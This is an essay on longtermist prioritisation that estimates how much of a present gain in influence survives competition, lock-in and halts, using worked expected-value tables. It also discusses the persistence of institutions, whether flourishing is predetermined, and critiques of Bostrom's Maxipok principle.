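Suppose a campaign for animal welfare succeeds, so that people who care about animals hold 15% of the world's wealth and power instead of 10%. How much of that gain lasts depends on whether competition stops, what it rewards and how many end states it has. We can combine the answers by sorting the possible futures into four cases, estimating the probability of each, and multiplying that probability by the case's pass-through, which is the expected long-run gain for each point gained today.

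| Case | Probability | Pass-through | Long-run gain from 5 points today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition stops, and shares stay as they are | 0.3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Competition continues but favours no values over others | 0.2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Competition leads to one end state | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Competition leads to one of several end states | 0.1 | 1 on average | 0.5 |

The expected gain is 3 points. The probabilities are only illustrative, though Assadi's lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future limits how high the first of them can be.

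The pass-through in the last row is an average. Suppose that in the long run either everyone cares about animals or nobody does, depending on whether the share who care starts above or below a threshold. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0% to 100%, there is a 5% chance that it lies between 10% and 15%. If it does, the campaign raises the long-run share from 0% to 100%. Otherwise, the campaign has no long-run effect. The expected long-run gain is therefore 5 points, the same as the gain today.

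### How the result moves

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Expected long-run gain |
|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 points |
| A halt has a probability of 0.1, and a single end state 0.6 | 2.0 |
| The threshold lies somewhere between 40% and 60% | 2.5 |
| The threshold lies somewhere between 5% and 25% | 5.0 |
| Selection works against the value for 100 generations before a halt | 2.2 |
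| Selection favours the value for 100 generations before a halt | 4.3 |

The last two rows assume a 1% difference in fitness per generation. If selection works against people who care about animals, their share falls to 3.9% without the campaign and 6.1% with it, so the halt preserves a gap of about 2 percentage points. If selection favours them, their share rises to 23% without the campaign and 32% with it, and the halt preserves a gap of 9 points.

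A hundred human generations take about 2,500 years, so a halt this century would come before such weak selection had much effect. But AI systems might go through 100 cycles of training and deployment in a few decades.

The first case also assumes that a halt leaves everyone with what they have. If one group instead conquers the rest, a group with 15% of the world's power ends up with everything or nothing. Pass-through is still 1 if each group's chance of winning equals its share, but it is close to zero if the largest group always wins.

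The value of a larger share of the future depends on how much better the resulting world would be. If a world run by people who care about animals would be worth 60 and any other world 50, 3 extra percentage points of influence add 0.3, which is 3% of the difference. If there is a 40% chance that the campaigners are wrong and their world would be worth only 40, the expected benefit falls to 0.06. This doubt about the direction of the effect reduces the benefit by four-fifths, more than any change in the table does. These figures also assume that civilisation survives and that no later event cancels the effect, as happens in Tarsney's model.

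### Spreading a value

For someone who wants to spread a value, the most uncertain step is judging whether the value puts its holders at a competitive disadvantage. If it does, none of the gain lasts (third row of the first table); otherwise, all of it does (second row). Advocates have some control over this, because they can look for ways to act on the value that put its holders at little disadvantage, or build groups whose members do better as more people join.

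They may also need to change institutions. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should learn, describes values and institutions as a "joint equilibrium" in which each helps the other persist. A value that spreads without laws that support it may therefore fade, as a convention fades when too few people follow it.

AI systems could keep a value in place by other means. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) model how norms change in a population that often uses AI. They warn that values may lock in if the AI systems' values don't adapt as people's do. A campaign that succeeded just before values locked in could have a lasting effect, but so could any mistake in the values it spread.

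The direction is fairly predictable at first, because campaigns can measure whether they are winning people over. It is harder to predict what those people's successors will do. Concern for animals might grow into concern for digital minds, or into a project to eliminate predators.

### Founding an institution

An institution has to survive until something can preserve it, and this is the most doubtful step. About half of national constitutions end within 18 years. If that rate stayed constant, a new constitution would have a 25% chance of lasting 36 years and a 3% chance of lasting 90. If a halt is 90 years away, most of the expected effect will be lost before then.

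A founder close to the halt has a better chance of shaping the far future. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that the constitution of a global government could last for an extremely long time. Older institutions matter if they influence that constitution. MacAskill gives the example of the American founders. Their liberal values would shape the long run if the United States won the race to superintelligence and the new order then included AI-enforced institutions based on those values. Either condition could fail, and nobody in 1787 could have planned for them.

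The direction of the effect is easiest to predict for rules with a limited purpose. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Assadi, suggests treaties that lapse unless their members renew them, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. Such rules keep options open by delaying decisions, which helps if later decision-makers are wiser or better informed but does harm if they are worse.

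### Influence at the moment of a halt

Influence over who holds power when competition stops, or over what AI systems value at that point, avoids most of the earlier losses. Selection has little time left to erode it, so pass-through is close to 1. But this influence counts only if competition does stop. With the illustrative probabilities, a gain of 5 points at that moment is therefore worth 1.5 points in expectation.

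However, the number of points may be much larger because so few people might make the decision. Someone with a one in a thousand chance of changing which of two groups gained permanent control would shift 0.1 points of the entire future, or 0.03 after allowing for the chance that no halt occurs. That is a hundredth of what the animal welfare campaign achieved, but it would be a large effect for one person.

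The greatest doubt is whether a halt will come and whether anyone can recognise it in time. A commenter on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026) expects the first missions to other galaxies to lock in the values of whoever sends them. Hutchinson replied that later probes might overtake the early ones. If they did, the first launch would be the wrong moment to worry about. For example, a probe travelling at half the speed of light takes 5 million years to reach a galaxy 2.5 million light-years away. One that left 2 million years later at 90% of the speed of light would arrive about 220,000 years earlier.

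Some judgements about direction are easier than others. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship would probably be worse than shared power, partly because groups with different moral views could trade, each giving up what it cares about least. It is harder to say which of two large countries should lead. How firmly to fix an AI system's values is also unclear, because fixing them preserves any mistakes they contain, but leaving them adaptable means they may drift.

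### How much this century may settle

All three choices matter more if a halt is likely soon. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, which is an estimate of how much will be settled by 2100. Suppose the future will be either excellent or worthless, with even odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction.

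In the 2025 Forethought essay, MacAskill's first reason for expecting so much to be settled is timing. He cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that put the chance of artificial general intelligence arriving at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. If AI then speeds up its own development, a small lead could become decisive, and a dominant country or alliance would probably act to protect its position.

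Rulers would also have respectable reasons to tighten control. For instance, new technology might let small groups build biological weapons, and the surveillance that prevents this would also help the rulers stay in power. Rulers who expected to live for thousands of years would have stronger selfish reasons to preserve the existing order. The first owners of easily defended star systems could keep them even without these motives.

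These reasons make it plausible that a lot will be settled, but none of them yields the figure of one third. People can also influence only part of the variance that disappears, because some of it will depend on unforeseeable accidents and some on technical facts, such as how easy it is to defend a star system.

In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's essay, MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. The chance is lower for events whose effect is predictable. He put the chance of an event that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. The two kinds of event differ less in expected effect than in probability, because stopping the spread of life would eliminate all of the future's value, while an event of the first kind might change it by only a few per cent. If that change were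 5%, the expected effect would be 2.5% of the future's value (50% of 5%), compared with 1% (1% of 100%) for stopping the spread of life.

Hutchinson still has a strong intuition that the effects of most actions fade, often within years. She points out that many attempts to cause lasting change have failed, and that new technology has often upset the balance of power, which advanced AI could do again. But she isn't sure her intuition applies to a world that AI has transformed. She also warns against treating the chance of other lock-ins as zero while assuming that preventing extinction has a permanent effect. If humans die out a few decades later, saving them this decade has no lasting effect.

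### Whether the outcome is already fixed

A 10% chance of a great future could mean that people's choices will decide the outcome. It could also mean that the outcome is already almost settled, with a 10% chance that it is great and a 90% chance that it is mediocre. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), by Fin Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato, compares this to lobbying a city council. A bill might have even odds because the members are undecided, or because the mayor has already decided for everyone and you don't know what the decision was. Lobbying is more useful when the members are undecided.

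Let p be the true chance of "flourishing", which means reaching a mostly great future if civilisation survives. Imagine running many copies of the present world with tiny differences, and counting the fraction of survivors that flourish. The model assumes that a unit of effort always shifts the log-odds of flourishing by the same amount, α. The probability then rises by about α × p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. If we're unsure of p, the expected gain is

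α × (p̄(1 − p̄) − Var(p))

where p̄ is the average of our guesses and Var(p) is their variance. If p is certainly 10%, the gain is 0.09α. If p has a 90% chance of being 1% and a 10% chance of being 91%, the average is still 10%, but the gain is only 0.017α.

Under the essay's best guess at the real uncertainty, this reduces the expected gain from work on flourishing by about 60%. The reduction for work on survival is smaller because we know more about survival. Nuclear near misses suggest that it is not guaranteed, but it is easy to imagine humanity surviving with roughly its present technology. Relative to work on flourishing, work on survival therefore looks about twice as good as before.

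Moorhouse regards a factor of two as small when everything else is so uncertain. There may also be more room to improve the quality of the future than to raise the chance of survival. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill expects a surviving civilisation to achieve only 5–10% of the value it could. If the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving civilisation would achieve 7.5% of its potential value, raising that share by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of survival by almost 11 points. But a one-point gain may be far harder to achieve in one than in the other.

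A reply to the forum summary, *Is flourishing predetermined?*, objects that a smooth curve is a poor fit because possible futures fall at distinct levels. Humanity might stagnate, stay on Earth for a billion years, surround the sun with solar collectors, or settle one galaxy or many. The range from biological humans on Earth to digital minds that wait for the universe to cool could span some 60 orders of magnitude. If so, which level a civilisation reaches matters more than the boundary between flourishing and not flourishing.

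The essay also recommends acting as if the factors you can't control will turn out well. Suppose one project adds 2 percentage points to the chance of survival in worlds with a 1% chance of flourishing, and another adds 1 percentage point in worlds where that chance is 50%. If both kinds of world are equally likely, the second project is worth 25 times as much. Similarly, among the four cases, the one where competition leads to a single end state is irrelevant to choosing between two campaigns to change shares, because neither would have a lasting effect. It matters only when comparing such campaigns with something else, such as preventing extinction or helping people alive today.

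### Is survival enough?

Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle recommends maximising the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This term covers extinction and anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* summarises MacAskill and Assadi's objections to the principle, and their full paper gives a way to measure what it leaves out. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if we do. For an action x and a baseline b in which nobody acts:

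change in value = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of improving the future that follows. In the paper's example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the first term is 1 and the second is −5. Maxipok favours the world government, even though that choice lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

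The principle would be safe if nearly all futures were either excellent or almost worthless and no action could lead to anything in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this Dichotomy and examine three arguments for it:

- Any decent civilisation might eventually become nearly ideal. They reply that a lasting dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. They also doubt that cultural evolution could force every society into one form, since people could come to understand it and coordinate to prevent it.
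- Value might have a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations would reach. But suffering seems to have no such limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously.
- The best use of resources might be thousands of times better than the rest. Even so, different groups might control different parts of space, and the total value would depend on how much the best group held.

The reply about cultural evolution is weaker than the others. It relies on future people coordinating, and Assadi explains at length in earlier work why they might fail to do so.

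Owen Cotton-Barratt, the researcher whose idea was developed into the model of flourishing, considers it a "type error" to call Maxipok false, because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which should be judged by whether it gives better advice than other rules. Cotton-Barratt also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy plausible, in which most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures leave less than a tenth of the value and so already count as existential catastrophes. In that case, MacAskill and Assadi would be right that exceptions exist, but Maxipok might still guide most decisions well.

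Maxipok also has a practical advantage, because rival governments can agree not to end the world more easily than they can agree on which values should govern it. If space ends up divided among thousands of groups, their average might be hard to change, though a campaign that moved 5% of the territory from worse groups to better ones would change it however many groups there were.

MacAskill and Assadi add that Maxipok would be too broad even if only extinction had lasting effects, because it also guards against AI takeovers that leave a civilisation behind.

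### Mistakes that distort the estimate

It is easy to count the same future twice when it has several names. If someone gives a world government a 20% chance, a binding treaty 15% and a permanent dictatorship 10%, they might add these to get a 45% chance of a halt. But if the dictatorship would itself be a world government, the total is at most 35%. Doubts can also be counted twice. The four-case calculation already gives a pass-through of zero to futures whose outcome is fixed, so then cutting the result by Moorhouse and Attubato's 60% is justified only if the cut reflects some other doubt.

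Treating a change in timing as a permanent change can cause much larger errors. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Hutchinson's essay, considers a European ban on keeping hens in battery cages. Grilo guesses that even a permanent ban would end the use of cages only about 3 to 10 years sooner. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and the ban would last a million years. Crediting the campaign with 1% of that period gives 10,000 years. If the ban ends the use of cages only five years sooner, the correct figure is 1% of five years, or 0.05 years, so the first estimate is 200,000 times too high.

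People also overestimate persistence when they judge it from survivors such as the American constitution. This mistake is harder to correct for religions, companies and social movements than for constitutions, because their failures are harder to count.

Finally, rivals' responses can reduce the gain. If opponents of the animal welfare campaign win back 3 of its 5 points, the expected long-run gain falls from 3 points to 1.2. The response will probably be strongest where influence would last longest. MacAskill's reasons for expecting a halt imply that powerful people will see the halt's value and try to control it, so each point of influence may be hardest to win when it is worth most. Acting early may be easier, but more of an early gain can disappear before the halt.
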